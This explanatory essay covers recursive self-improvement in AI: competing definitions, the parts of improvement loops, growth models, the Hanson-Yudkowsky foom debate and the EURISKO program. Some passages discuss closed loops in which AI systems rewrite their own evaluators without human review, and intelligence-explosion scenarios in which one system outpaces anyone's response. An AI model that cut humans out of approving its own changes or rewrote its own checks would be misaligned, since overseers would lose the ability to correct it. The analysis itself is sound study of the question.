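# Recursive self-improvement: what the term means and which systems meet it

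## What the term means and how to test a system against it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system makes improvements that increase its own or its successor's ability to make further improvements. The idea is almost as old as AI research, but for most of its history it appeared only in theoretical papers and a few small experimental programs. By 2026, several AI companies were openly pursuing it, and their models were writing much of the code used to build the next generation of models.

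Writers on recursive self-improvement tend to conflate three claims. The feedback claim is that a system's gains increase its ability to make further gains. The closed-loop claim is that AI proposes, tests, selects and installs each change without waiting for a human. The acceleration claim is that progress therefore speeds up. None of these guarantees the others. A laboratory can have feedback while people approve every change. A closed loop can make thousands of changes with little net improvement, and progress can speed up simply because spending increases.

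### Good's argument

Discussions of the term usually start with the statistician I. J. Good. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines". Good thought this would unquestionably lead to an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in machine intelligence as machines design better machines. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quotes the passage, including its conclusion that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make".

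*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, spells out a series of steps that Good's argument leaves implicit. A first machine designs a second, the second designs a third, and each is better than the last at intellectual work, including designing machines. Good's premises cover the start of this series. If humans built the first machine and it is a better designer than they are, it can presumably build something better than itself. The series keeps going at the same pace only if each machine's extra skill is enough to find the next improvement, which may be harder to find. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, recounts how the philosopher David Chalmers made this assumption explicit. Chalmers's "proportionality thesis" is that increases in intelligence bring proportionate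 increases in the capacity to design the next generation. If the thesis is false, the series could go on forever in smaller and smaller steps.

I. J. Good's definition also has a problem, because it measures the machine against "any man", a single person. Vinding replies in *When Machines Improve Machines* that new machines come from a large system of many people, tools and existing machines, not from human ingenuity alone. A program could outthink every individual chip engineer and still contribute less to the next chip than the rest of the industry. Good's argument probably survives this, since people could run many copies of the program, but the program would have to do much more than beat one clever person.

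Good expected feedback, a closed loop and acceleration together. He wrote in his abstract that later machines "will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines". Later writers have each kept only some of these elements in their definitions.

### What the definitions require

The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site that hosted much of the early debate on AI risk, defines RSI as improving one's own ability to make self-improvements. It associates the idea with "seed AI", Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an initial AI designed to understand and rewrite itself. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, similarly says the system has to get "better at getting better". In June 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used a different standard. Its *When AI builds itself* defines RSI as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor",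 and the company added that it had not reached that point.

A system can easily meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. A company whose AI designs and trains each new model with no human help would satisfy Anthropic's definition, even if every new model were better at medicine and law but no better at AI research. It would fail Yampolskiy's because the improver never gets better at improving. If human researchers instead use a model to speed up their training code, get a stronger model sooner, and use that model to speed up the code again, the ability to improve does rise from round to round. But people still choose every experiment, so the team doesn't have RSI by Anthropic's definition.

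Definitions differ just as much on whether gains have to grow. Yampolskiy writes that a true RSI system would escape diminishing returns and that its improvements "would become more substantial with time", but elsewhere in the paper he allows for RSI software that manages only one fundamental improvement, and for an upper limit on how many are possible. These positions are hard to reconcile. The more permissive one is easier to apply, since under the strict one nobody could use the term until a process had run long enough to show that it wasn't slowing down. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* is even more permissive, using "RSI" for everything from humans doing nearly all the work to humans doing none, and including loops whose gains quickly fizzle out. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) falls somewhere in between. It requires that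 an AI system contribute to improving the mechanisms that govern its future capabilities, and treats the degree of human involvement as a separate matter.

| Definition | Must the system get better at improving? | Must humans be out of the loop? | Must gains grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong wiki | Yes | Not specified | Presented as a consequence |
| Yampolskiy | Yes | Only for "direct" RSI | Yes in one passage, no in another |
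| Anthropic | Not specified | Yes | No |
| *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* | AI must help to build better AI | No | No |
| Gong and colleagues | AI must help to improve the mechanisms of improvement | No | No |

Journalists and companies used the term more loosely than any of these authors. Brandom's *RSI is the new AGI* (2026) compared it with AGI, artificial general intelligence, another label that people use confidently without agreeing on its meaning. Two startups, Recursive Superintelligence and Ricursive Intelligence, took their names from the term. The Star's *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (2026) put the value of each at around $4 billion and warned readers not to confuse them. Recursive Superintelligence had raised $650 million with fewer than 30 employees and no released product, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup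 just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026).

The same company's work could fall under two standards within a month. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the term RSI to AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research, a phrase from an Anthropic research agenda. In June, Anthropic published a far stricter definition, and Scientific American paraphrased its "fully autonomously" as "with little human input". Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reported that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck had earlier said GPT-5 "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop", because one model helps generate training data for the next. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark was more careful. Béchard's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* quotes him denying that "self-improving AI" had arrived and describing instead "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy".

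### Yampolskiy's three levels

Yampolskiy sorts self-changing software into three levels. One of these, self-modification, is change without improvement. For example, a computer virus may rewrite its own code each time it spreads so that detection software fails to recognise it, while the underlying algorithm stays the same.

Self-improvement makes software better at something. A genetic algorithm, for example, generates many variants of a set of parameters, scores them against a fixed measure of fitness, and breeds the next batch from those that score highest. Performance improves quickly at first and then more slowly as the easy gains run out, but the breeding procedure does not change. Yudkowsky calls this non-recursive optimisation because one component optimises another.

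In recursive self-improvement, each new version of a system is better than the original at optimising future versions. Yampolskiy adds that the system must have the potential to replace its original algorithm with a completely different approach more than once. In 2015 he knew of no working software that qualified.

What separates ordinary self-improvement from RSI, then, is the kind of gain. In first-order improvement a system gets better at its tasks but no better at improving itself. In second-order improvement it gets better at making improvements. Yampolskiy applies the distinction strictly: a system that buys more memory of the type it already has will run better, but to qualify it would have to engineer a faster type of memory. This seems a little too strict. A research system with twice the hardware can run roughly twice as many experiments in a month, and its improvements will probably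 arrive sooner. Still, the purchase depends on a budget, and the system's skill doesn't by itself allow it to make the next one. (The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall has suggested that an AI might do better to earn money and buy hardware from firms such as Intel than to rewrite itself. That would be a loop of a kind, running through the whole economy.)

Yampolskiy also splits RSI by who does the work. In direct RSI the system is responsible for all the modifications, while in indirect RSI it collaborates with human scientists or other AI systems. A familiar example is human computer scientists using steadily better software to build better AI. He writes that this isn't really self-improvement, since the scientists "themselves remain unenhanced", but he still classifies it as indirect RSI. The classification is unclear because "self" could mean the software alone, with the scientists as outside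 helpers, or the software and scientists together, in which case only part of the system is improving.

### Which "self" is improving

Even with a single program, it becomes unclear what the "self" is after a few rewrites because, as Yampolskiy observes, new code may have replaced most of the old. He suggests, perhaps not entirely seriously, reading RSI as "Recursive Source-code Improvement". On that reading, the system is trying to create a different system that is better at the same goals, rather than to improve itself.

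In Anthropic's definition, the improvement happens across a line of models, each of which builds the next, and the original model can stay unchanged. This fits how AI companies work, because they train a new model and release it alongside or in place of the old one. The process is recursive only if each model is better at building models than the one before it.

Eric Drexler defines the term more broadly. His 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, holds that recursive improvement is "systemic, not internal to distinct systems or agents". He argues that advances in AI let people automate human tasks piece by piece, including the parts of AI research that humans still do. Each part they automate speeds up work on the rest, and no program has to inspect or rewrite itself. His examples, already in use in 2017, were software that searched for better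 neural-network designs and software that searched for better training algorithms. In both, humans defined the space of possibilities. His later essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* keeps to this view, contrasting "a systemic process in which specialized tools automate routine tasks" with the older image of one entity modifying itself toward superintelligence.

A claim that a system improves itself should specify what the system includes, because that choice can change whether the improvement counts as recursive. The LessWrong wiki says that human progress so far is self-improvement but not recursive, because people today have the same brains as their ancestors fifty thousand years ago. That follows if the self is a human being. It looks wrong if the self is humanity's whole research system, because writing, universities and computers all made that system better at producing further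 discoveries without changing anyone's brain. But on this wider reading, recursive self-improvement has been going on for centuries, mostly at a pace people could live with, so finding it in an AI company would tell us little about whether an intelligence explosion is coming.

### The parts of an improvement loop

Most recent candidates for RSI are built around a language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce text and code. On its own, the model answers a prompt and stops. Its harness, which is the code, prompts, tools and memory around it, turns it into an agent that can pursue a goal over many steps. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out that anyone, including the agent running inside a harness, can inspect and edit it. That makes the harness the most concrete thing for an agent to rewrite. Usefully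 changing the model's weights, the numbers in which training stores what the model has learned, takes more training.

Every loop also needs an evaluator, which decides whether a change is an improvement. It may be a proof checker, a test suite, another model acting as judge, or a person. Chen and colleagues include the evaluator in their definition of self-improvement, because "better" has no meaning until something measures it. They also rank evaluators by reliability, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided assessment of its own work at the bottom, and find that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger with more reliable evaluators. Choosing an evaluator is straightforward for narrow tasks but not for general intelligence. Yampolskiy asks how to compare two systems when one plays better chess and the other better poker, and argues that every change involves a trade-off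 of this kind. He also notes that a system growing more intelligent would eventually have to test for intelligence above its own level, which nobody knows how to do.

Gong and colleagues write a single round of improvement in a compact form. Let Sₜ be the system at round t: its hardware and software base, its harness and memory, and its weights. An updater Uₜ uses the system's current state and recent experience to generate candidate changes. An evaluator Jₜ guides the choice of one of them, Δₜ. The loop then commits that change, giving

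Sₜ₊₁ = F(Sₜ, Δₜ).

The paper calls a change persistent adaptation if it affects only S and lasts beyond the current task. It reserves "recursive" for changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit later updates, which means changes to U or J. Systems are hard to classify when S and U overlap. A coding agent that edits its own harness and then scores higher on a programming benchmark has certainly changed S. It has also changed U only if the new harness makes its next round of edits better, which the benchmark score doesn't measure.

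Writing proposal, selection and commitment as separate steps also helps with the question of human involvement, because a person can be present at some of them and absent from others. Chen and colleagues make this one of two axes on which they place the whole literature. Their first axis is what the system improves:

- its behaviour while in use, including its outputs, harness and memory (393 papers)
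- its own weights, through training on data or rewards that it generates (340)
- its evaluator (318)
- the process of AI research itself (139)

The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. The second axis is how closed the loop is. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human *on* the loop, an automatic signal evaluates each change, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its improvements with no human review.

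Nearly everything in the survey has a human on the loop, and closed loops are rare in every category. Chen and colleagues consider the most consequential closed loops to be those in which a system rewrites its own evaluator. They can count only what people publish, and they acknowledge that they can't see most of the work inside the leading companies, where closed loops would probably appear first. They also set another standard, reserving "open-ended" RSI for systems that modify the criteria or machinery of improvement as well as themselves, with no fixed external measure. They call everything else bounded self-refinement. An AI that redesigned itself a hundred times against one unchanging test would still be bounded by that standard, however capable it became, but it would count as RSI under Yampolskiy's definition.

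### Feedback and growth

To see how much of this a growth curve can reveal, suppose a system starts with a capability of 100. Each round of improvement adds a fixed 10 points in one version and 10% of the current level in the other.

| Round | Fixed gain of 10 | Gain of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 121 |
| 10 | 200 | 259 |
| 20 | 300 | 673 |
| 30 | 400 | 1,745 |

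With the fixed gain, a system at 300 is no better at improving itself than it was at 100, whereas with the percentage gain its improvements get bigger as it becomes more capable. The two versions are identical after one round and only one point apart after two, so a short run of good results is weak evidence of which process produced them.

According to the LessWrong wiki, self-improvement alone gives linear gains, while improving the ability to self-improve gives exponentially larger ones, but neither claim holds in general.

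Feedback can die out. Yampolskiy's example is a program that optimises human-written source code for speed and is then given its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3% (his figures are illustrative), and after a few more passes it reaches a fixed point and gains nothing. The first two gains compound to about 24%, which is nearly all the improvement available. The feedback is real, because each pass produces a more efficient optimiser, which the next pass uses. But the new version mostly applies the same tricks faster, and it has already applied them to itself. To improve further it would have to discover new tricks, and running faster doesn't give it any. Chalmers's proportionality thesis fails in this case after a single round.

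Exponential growth can also happen without feedback. Suppose a laboratory starts with ten researchers, each of whom adds one point of capability per round, and hires 10% more researchers every round. The gains are 10, then 11, then 12.1, so capability goes from 100 to 110, 121 and 133.1, exactly as in the 10% column of the table. This growth comes entirely from hiring, since no researcher gets better at the job and the AI doesn't help them.

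*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, has been growing about tenfold a year. The estimate multiplies annual growth of 1.5 times in computing power per dollar, 2.5 times in hardware spending and 3 times in algorithmic efficiency, which gives 11.25, rounded down. Rising investment alone accounts for a large share of that growth. The report treats recursive self-improvement separately, as the one factor that could push growth beyond exponential, and suggests that partial loops could contribute too, such as AI that creates better training data for its successors. Growing inputs also drive technological progress as a whole in Charles Jones's economic model, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes. In that model, ideas get harder to find, and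 technology grows exponentially only because the population does. But population growth isn't wholly independent of technology, since better technology contributed to it.

An exponential curve is weak evidence of recursion. A better test is to hold the inputs fixed. If a laboratory's growth came from hiring, its gains settle at a constant number of points per round once hiring stops, whereas a system with 10% feedback keeps improving by 10% per round. Companies that spend more on computing power every year can rarely run this test.

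"Acceleration" can mean that absolute gains get larger or that the growth rate rises. At a steady 10% growth rate, only the absolute gains increase. AI was growing exponentially before it did much AI research, so further exponential growth at the same rate would continue the existing trend. The more dramatic scenarios require the rate itself to rise, and whether it would is a question for growth models.

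### Four questions for any system

Anyone who wants to know what a given system has achieved can ask four things about it.

1. **What does it change?** It might be an answer, a harness, a set of weights, an evaluator, or the research process that produces the next model. This also fixes which "self" is at issue.
2. **Does the change improve the improver?** Higher scores on ordinary tasks show only first-order improvement. To show second-order improvement, someone has to set the old and new versions the same improvement job, with the same resources, and compare what they produce.
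3. **Who proposes the change, who judges it, and who installs it?** These can have different answers, and the loop is closed only if AI does all three, along with the testing.
4. **Do the gains continue over many rounds?** One good round is compatible with any of the growth patterns above, including the one that stops.

A chatbot that criticises its own answer and tries again fails the second question. *When intelligence learns to invent itself* describes this as spending more computation on a better result, and the model is unchanged afterwards. Yampolskiy's optimiser passes the second question for a round or two, then fails the fourth.

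The third question is the easiest to answer too generously. A system can propose and install its own changes for weeks unattended, even though each change must pass a test that a person wrote before the system started. Such a system meets the definition of a closed loop because it runs without waiting for human input. But a person still decided what counts as better, and if the test measures the wrong thing, the system will keep improving at that thing until someone notices.

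## Yudkowsky's seed AI and the dispute over what would be new

Yudkowsky expected people to do much more for a seed AI than write the test. In an email from late 1999, he imagined a seed AI redesigning its code and architecture to become more intelligent, using the extra intelligence to redesign itself again, and continuing until it reached the limits of its hardware or became clever enough to invent nanotechnology. But in the plans he wrote over the next few years, humans do almost all the early work.

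### What a seed AI has to understand

Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002; published as a book chapter in 2007) is mostly about general intelligence, because he thought a system without any would gain very little from access to its own code. In a February 2002 email, he guessed that 80% of the effort of building a seed AI would go into general intelligence, 10% into making the AI self-improving, and 10% into making it "Friendly", his term for an AI whose goals are good for people.

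Self-understanding comes in degrees. An optimising compiler, which translates a programmer's code into faster machine code, has almost none, because it changes the code without understanding its purpose. A better system would know what a piece of code is for and could recognise that two differently written programs do the same job. A more advanced one could measure some aspect of its own thinking, such as how quickly it brings a useful concept to mind, identify the algorithm responsible, and try alternatives. A full seed AI could connect what intelligence is to how its own thinking works, and connect that to its source code and stored data.

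In 2002 Yudkowsky thought existing AI could not even recognise what two such programs have in common. Coding models now do this easily, but they are still a long way from the full version, partly because a language model's abilities are mostly in its weights, which nobody (including the model) can read the way a programmer reads code.

Humans have to make the first improvements because the AI needs intelligence to improve its intelligence, and at the start it has very little. Yudkowsky expected a young AI to understand only small parts of itself, and to improve them only where programmers supplied a simple measure of success. Being the system it was studying would give it no special insight, so it would have the same trouble as with any other complicated system. *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a message about his longer document *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, sets modest first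 goals. The parts should work separately and then produce a single "choreographed" thought, with programmers working out every step beforehand.

As the AI improved, it would take over more of the work. But a project could automate much of its programming and still be what Yudkowsky called "strongly" programmer-dominated if people supplied nearly all the creative ideas. Later summaries tend to leave out this period of human involvement. *Seed AI*, an Alignment Forum wiki entry by prhodes, Dixon-Luinenburg and colleagues, defines a seed AI as one that rewrites its own source code "without human intervention" and requires it to preserve its original goals through every rewrite.

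Each component that the AI improves becomes partly its own work. If the AI later gets smarter for any reason, including a programmer's change, it can improve that component again. Yudkowsky warned that this second round of improvements might not make a third possible. He compared the process to a ladder and asked whether the AI, on reaching one rung, would see enough new improvements to reach the next.

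### A fixed brain and a growing culture

Human progress also feeds on itself, so Yudkowsky had to explain why an AI would be different. His 2002 paper separates an improving process from the material it works on. In weak self-improvement, the material builds on itself while the process stays roughly constant. His main example is human culture, because, according to the LessWrong wiki, knowledge builds up but brains hardly change. In strong self-improvement, gains in the material also make the process more intelligent.

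Science arguably gives people second-order improvement already, but Yudkowsky makes the narrower claim that no discovery has yet let people redesign the machinery that makes discoveries, whereas an AI with access to its own code could. He cautioned that a seed AI starts with a very weak improver, so the history of culture doesn't limit how slow its early progress could be or how fast its later progress could be.

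Eric Baum, who wrote *What is Thought?*, told Yudkowsky in 2006 that he saw no real distinction, because culture also improves thought itself. For example, people discovered the axiomatic method and pass it on through language, and it makes those who learn it better thinkers. Yudkowsky granted that much of our mental software might be cultural, but he compared learned methods to levers on an enormously complex machine that we didn't build. Telling a person to try to falsify their theories may improve their thinking, but carving the same advice on a rock does nothing, because the rock has no such machine.

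Yudkowsky also challenged Baum to try thinking his neurons into running at 200 MHz instead of 200 Hz. He called this a cheap shot, though a valid one, and culture indeed can't speed up neurons. But the example is about hardware. He thought equally large improvements to the brain's algorithms were probably possible, since evolution designed both blindly, but he had no comparable figure for them.

### Five levels

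Yudkowsky developed the distinction further in late 2008, in a blog debate with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. In the debate, "foom" means an AI improving its own capabilities very quickly. Yudkowsky sorted the causes behind any solved problem into five levels.

| Level | What it covers | Human example |
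|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | Whatever designs the thinking algorithms | Natural selection |
| Cognitive | The thinking algorithms | Neural circuitry |
| Metaknowledge | Knowledge of how to find things out | Science |
| Knowledge | Facts and theories | How gravity works |
| Object | A specific problem | Building a bridge |

The lower three levels form many loops. Better farming feeds more people, some of whom become full-time inventors, and some of those inventors improve farming. The top two levels barely change while this happens.

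Suppose someone asks a sophisticated AI to write a chess program. It applies its knowledge and its thinking algorithms much as a human programmer would. Then someone gives it another programming problem, to find a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI's own memory uses the old algorithm, the AI can install the new one in itself, so the object level and the metacognitive level are now the same.

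Hal Finney, a professional programmer, asked in the comments what "better" would mean here, since a new algorithm might store memories well but retrieve them badly. Yudkowsky replied that a sophisticated AI would know what its memory was for and could judge a change by how much it helped with everything else. He thought an AI without that insight would probably depend on its programmers. He assumed that a sophisticated AI could evaluate its own changes, which is one of the harder parts of the problem.

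He expected sudden jumps in capability to come from this merging of levels and from three more familiar processes. In a cascade, one development makes others possible. A cycle feeds its output back in as input, like a business that reinvests its profits. Insight is abstract knowledge that lets a mind skip most of a search. Recursion, in his sense, is a loop that reaches the thinking algorithms themselves, and he admitted that people have very little experience of it. He added a fifth item, "magic", for advances that a less intelligent mind wouldn't foresee, just as Victorians didn't foresee nanotechnology. The closest precedent he knew of was EURISKO, a 1980s program that rewrote its own rules but eventually stopped making progress.

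### Engelbart's tools

Hanson had opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool. Its tools help improve one another, and it keeps the improvements for its own developers until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. Groups of tools do sometimes improve one another rapidly, he said, but these bursts usually run out quickly, and no more than three in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

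The computer scientist Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying it. In 1962 he proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools for intellectual work, and his team began building tools that would help it build better ones. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

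Hanson considered this a nearly perfect test. Engelbart had a skilled team, a long head start and a real improvement loop, yet his tools don't seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson argued that a good tool needs a few key insights and then thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He asked why a single AI or a small team of AIs would be exempt from this constraint.

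Yudkowsky attributed the difference to "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for it or changes its structure. Hanson said he wasn't sure he understood the term. Yudkowsky later gave the rough example of a computer that makes people 10% better at various kinds of problem, only some of which involve computers. Unimproved brains still do most of the work of advancing computer technology, so each round of gains leads to a smaller one. He said the result might have been different if every mouse click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

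Hanson thought 10% was far too low for a modern office worker. Yudkowsky replied that most of an office worker's extra productivity doesn't go into making better tools, and that only the part that does can compound.

Engelbart's case doesn't settle the dispute. His team lost its funding before it could show how far its loop would go, and both explanations fit what happened. If Yudkowsky is right, an AI that can rewrite its own algorithms has removed the obstacle that stopped Engelbart. If Hanson is right, the AI still has thousands of small discoveries to make and would need some substitute for the community that normally makes them. Running many copies of itself might provide that substitute.

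### Whether the loop was new

Several commenters thought the loop was not new. Tim Tyler pointed out that computers already help to design computers, and do more of the work in each generation. He also counted sexual selection as an example, because brains choose the mates whose genes build the next brains. Yudkowsky thought this was silly, since nobody picks a partner for a slight mutation in the visual cortex that might make later mutations useful.

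The point about computers is harder to dismiss. Tyler expected one of the few dramatic changes still ahead to come when humans are no longer involved in the process. His claim is about who makes the improvements, while Yudkowsky's is about how deep they go. A system could have either property without the other. Software could design faster chips without human help and never change its own algorithms.

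Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's framing. He said that many innovations expand what people can deliberately change, and that each addition helps people improve the others, so he questioned why only changes to mental architecture should be called recursive. He argued that almost anything can look unprecedented or familiar depending on which features are emphasised, so forecasters have to justify their choice of abstraction. He also noted that although innovations had often opened new routes to growth, the growth rate had very rarely changed.

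Yudkowsky answered that people can't project old trends forward using an abstraction too coarse to include the new feedback loop. He compared this to applying the ordinary gas laws after the gas has collapsed into a black hole. He has a point, but physicists can calculate where the gas laws break down, whereas nobody could say how strong the AI feedback loop would be.

### Flatline or blow up

Yudkowsky based his argument about the strength of recursive self-improvement on past rates of progress. Natural selection put roughly constant pressure on brains, he said, and progress was linear or slightly accelerating. Brains of roughly constant design then produced science and technology, and progress was exponential or a little faster. If science and technology began to redesign the brains that produce them, he argued, progress should either level off or accelerate explosively. Only a very exact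 law of diminishing returns would produce a slow takeoff at a speed that humans would find natural.

He illustrated the flatline with a compiler that, like Yampolskiy's self-optimising program, improves itself. It makes programs 20% faster but always runs out of time before it has searched for every possible speed-up. After optimising itself, it gets 20% more done in the same time. The next version is 24% faster than the original and the one after it 24.8%, and the total speed-up never exceeds 25%. He called the arithmetic unrealistic. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, which he would write as *k* = 0.2, where *k* is the number of further improvements each improvement leads to.

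For any *k* below 1, the gains eventually run out, but their total can still be large. It is 1/(1 − *k*) times the first gain, which is ten times at *k* = 0.9 and a hundred times at *k* = 0.99.

The gap between flatlining and blowing up is also wider than he suggested. He didn't think anyone could describe a self-improving AI by solving simple equations, but a simple equation is enough to test the claim that almost nothing lies in between. Let *I* be capability, and suppose

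d*I*/d*t* = *cI*ᵖ.

The constant *c* sets the overall speed, and *p* measures how strongly current capability speeds up further gains. Every case in the table starts at *I* = 1 with an initial growth rate of 10% a year.

| *p* | After 10 years | After 19 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 2.0 | 2.9 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 12.3 |
| 1 (exponential) | 2.7 | 6.7 | 148 |
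| 1.5 | 4.0 | 400 | Infinite from year 20 |

With *p* at 0.5, capability is still growing by nearly 3% a year after half a century, about as fast as the world economy. For any *p* between 0 and 1, capability neither flatlines nor explodes, because its percentage growth rate keeps falling but never reaches zero.

Yudkowsky could reply that he was describing how things would look to humans, and that *c* matters too. If an AI does everything a thousand times faster, those fifty years take eighteen days. This is a good reply, but it relies on machine speed rather than recursion. It also works only if the slower parts of the process, such as building chips, speed up as well.

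So the argument depends on evidence that returns are high, and Yudkowsky's best evidence is evolution. He had already used it against Baum, who believed that finding the software for intelligence was NP-hard, which in practice means that the search gets exponentially longer as the problem grows. If that were true of the range evolution has searched, each small gain in intelligence should have taken vastly more generations than the last. But evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. The gains didn't require an especially large increase in brain size either, since a human brain is only about three times as large as you would expect in a primate of our size.

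This is decent evidence about brains up to the human level. Phil Goetz, another commenter, thought research followed a different pattern. People who keep working on one problem, such as making chips faster, need exponentially more resources to maintain steady progress, and knowledge as a whole grows quickly only because it spreads into new fields. An AI studying how to improve itself would be working in a single field. Yudkowsky asked Goetz to name an obstacle other than diminishing returns that an AI couldn't simply remove, and suggested that bureaucracy slows human economies but wouldn't slow an AI.

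He also admitted two loopholes in his argument, both of which he considered small. All the curves might change just beyond the part of history we can see, or deliberate design might have diminishing returns even though blind evolution had accelerating ones. The second loophole looks fairly large to anyone who accepts Goetz's examples, because chip research is deliberate design by intelligent people. Yudkowsky was also unsure of his premises. In 2006 he had stopped calling the growth of culture exponential and had doubted whether the last seven million years of hominid evolution had accelerated at all.

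Goetz said he wouldn't believe that a takeoff was almost inevitable until he saw equations with specific numbers in them.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) still had no such numbers, but he restated the dispute as a question they could help answer, namely what return an AI gets from using cognitive work to produce more or better cognition.

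Yudkowsky began with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Its growth depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. At a *k* of 1.0006, the reaction sustained itself and its intensity doubled every two minutes. It was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. The pace depends on how long each cycle takes as well as on how much it returns. An AI that has to wait for new chip factories has a long cycle, and one that can rewrite its software or rent more servers has a short one. Yudkowsky said he meant the pile as a simple case to start from, and that AI needn't resemble it.

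He described three possible outcomes:

- **Intelligence fizzle** (*k* below 1). Each step forward costs exponentially more work. If returns follow the natural logarithm, 1,000 units of work return 6.908. Adding that to the original investment raises the next return to 6.915, and later rounds barely change it.
- **Intelligence combustion** (*k* slightly above 1). AI gradually raises economic growth, and no single system contributes more than a tiny fraction of the progress. Yudkowsky thought this was roughly Hanson's position, and cited Hanson's prediction that the world economy would come to double every month to every year.
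- **Intelligence explosion** (*k* well above 1, with short cycles). One system improves its software and acquires more hardware faster than anyone can respond.

In 2008 Yudkowsky had treated the middle course as a narrow possibility that history had nearly ruled out. Now he treated it as a position to test alongside the others. The middle course would not be slow by ordinary standards, since the world economy takes more than twenty years to double at 3% growth.

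He proposed that each side write down its curve for returns on investment and say which historical observations would refute it. Chess shows why this is hard, since the shape of the curve depends partly on how playing strength is measured. As computing power grows exponentially, a fixed chess program can look ahead a steadily increasing number of moves, and its Elo rating (the standard measure of playing strength) also rises steadily. A graph of rating against computing power therefore looks like the fizzle. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one and an 800-point lead a hundred to one. The program's odds against a fixed opponent grow several times larger with each such increase in computing power, so a graph of those odds doesn't show the fizzle. The rating graph also leaves out improvements to the program, although by 2013 chess algorithms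 had recently been improving much faster than the hardware.

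## EURISKO, a program that rewrote its own rules

EURISKO, Greek for "I discover", was a program that could edit the rules it used to make discoveries. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began work on it more than twenty years before Yudkowsky described a seed AI. EURISKO helped Lenat win a national wargame tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, but its progress tapered off, and people still disagree about why.

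### AM and the problem of storing rules

EURISKO grew out of AM, an earlier program that explored mathematics. Lenat gave AM about 100 simple concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding something worth investigating. Each concept had a definition written as a short Lisp program, and AM made new concepts by editing old definitions. One definition tested whether two sets were equal. It took an item from the first set, checked that the second set also contained it, removed it from both, and repeated this until nothing remained. AM produced a version that removed an item from each set without checking that the items matched. This version tested whether two sets were the same size and led AM to the idea of number, as Lenat (1983) recounts in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*.

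AM then found prime numbers and unique factorisation, but slowed down afterwards. It had no heuristics for number theory and no way of creating any, so all its improvement was first-order. Haase (1987) recalled in *Discovery Systems* that AM had seemed to bring superintelligent machines "to our doorstep", but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed.

Lenat's remedy was to have the program explore heuristics as another subject. He expected this to be easy, but he wrote in *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on the program, that "time after time, the results were terrible". He eventually blamed the way he had stored the rules. Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small edit to a short Lisp definition often gives another meaningful definition. But each heuristic consisted of one large IF and one large THEN, sometimes more than a page each, and a small edit to that much code usually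 ruined it. Over six years, Lenat broke the rules into many smaller parts. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the same kinds of edit began to produce useful rules. Lenat and Brown concluded more generally in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) that representation has a crucial role in forming theories.

### How one rule changed another

EURISKO stored everything it worked with as a record with named slots. The record for an energy gun in the wargame had slots for the type of weapon, how it attacked, and a usefulness score from 0 to 1,000. A heuristic, or rule, was also a record, with slots for when it might apply, what it did, who or what had created it, and its own score. Because rules and guns had the same format, a rule that could edit records could also edit rules, including those that made other rules. Lenat called the decision not to separate rules from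 "meta-rules" the most important one in the design.

The heuristic H12 is an example of this cycle. H12 had succeeded many times, and another heuristic was to try generalising anything with such a record. EURISKO added this to its task list and eventually reached it. H12 had a quick preliminary test of whether it might be relevant, with several conditions joined by AND. One of EURISKO's heuristics replaced the AND with OR, creating a new rule, H12′.

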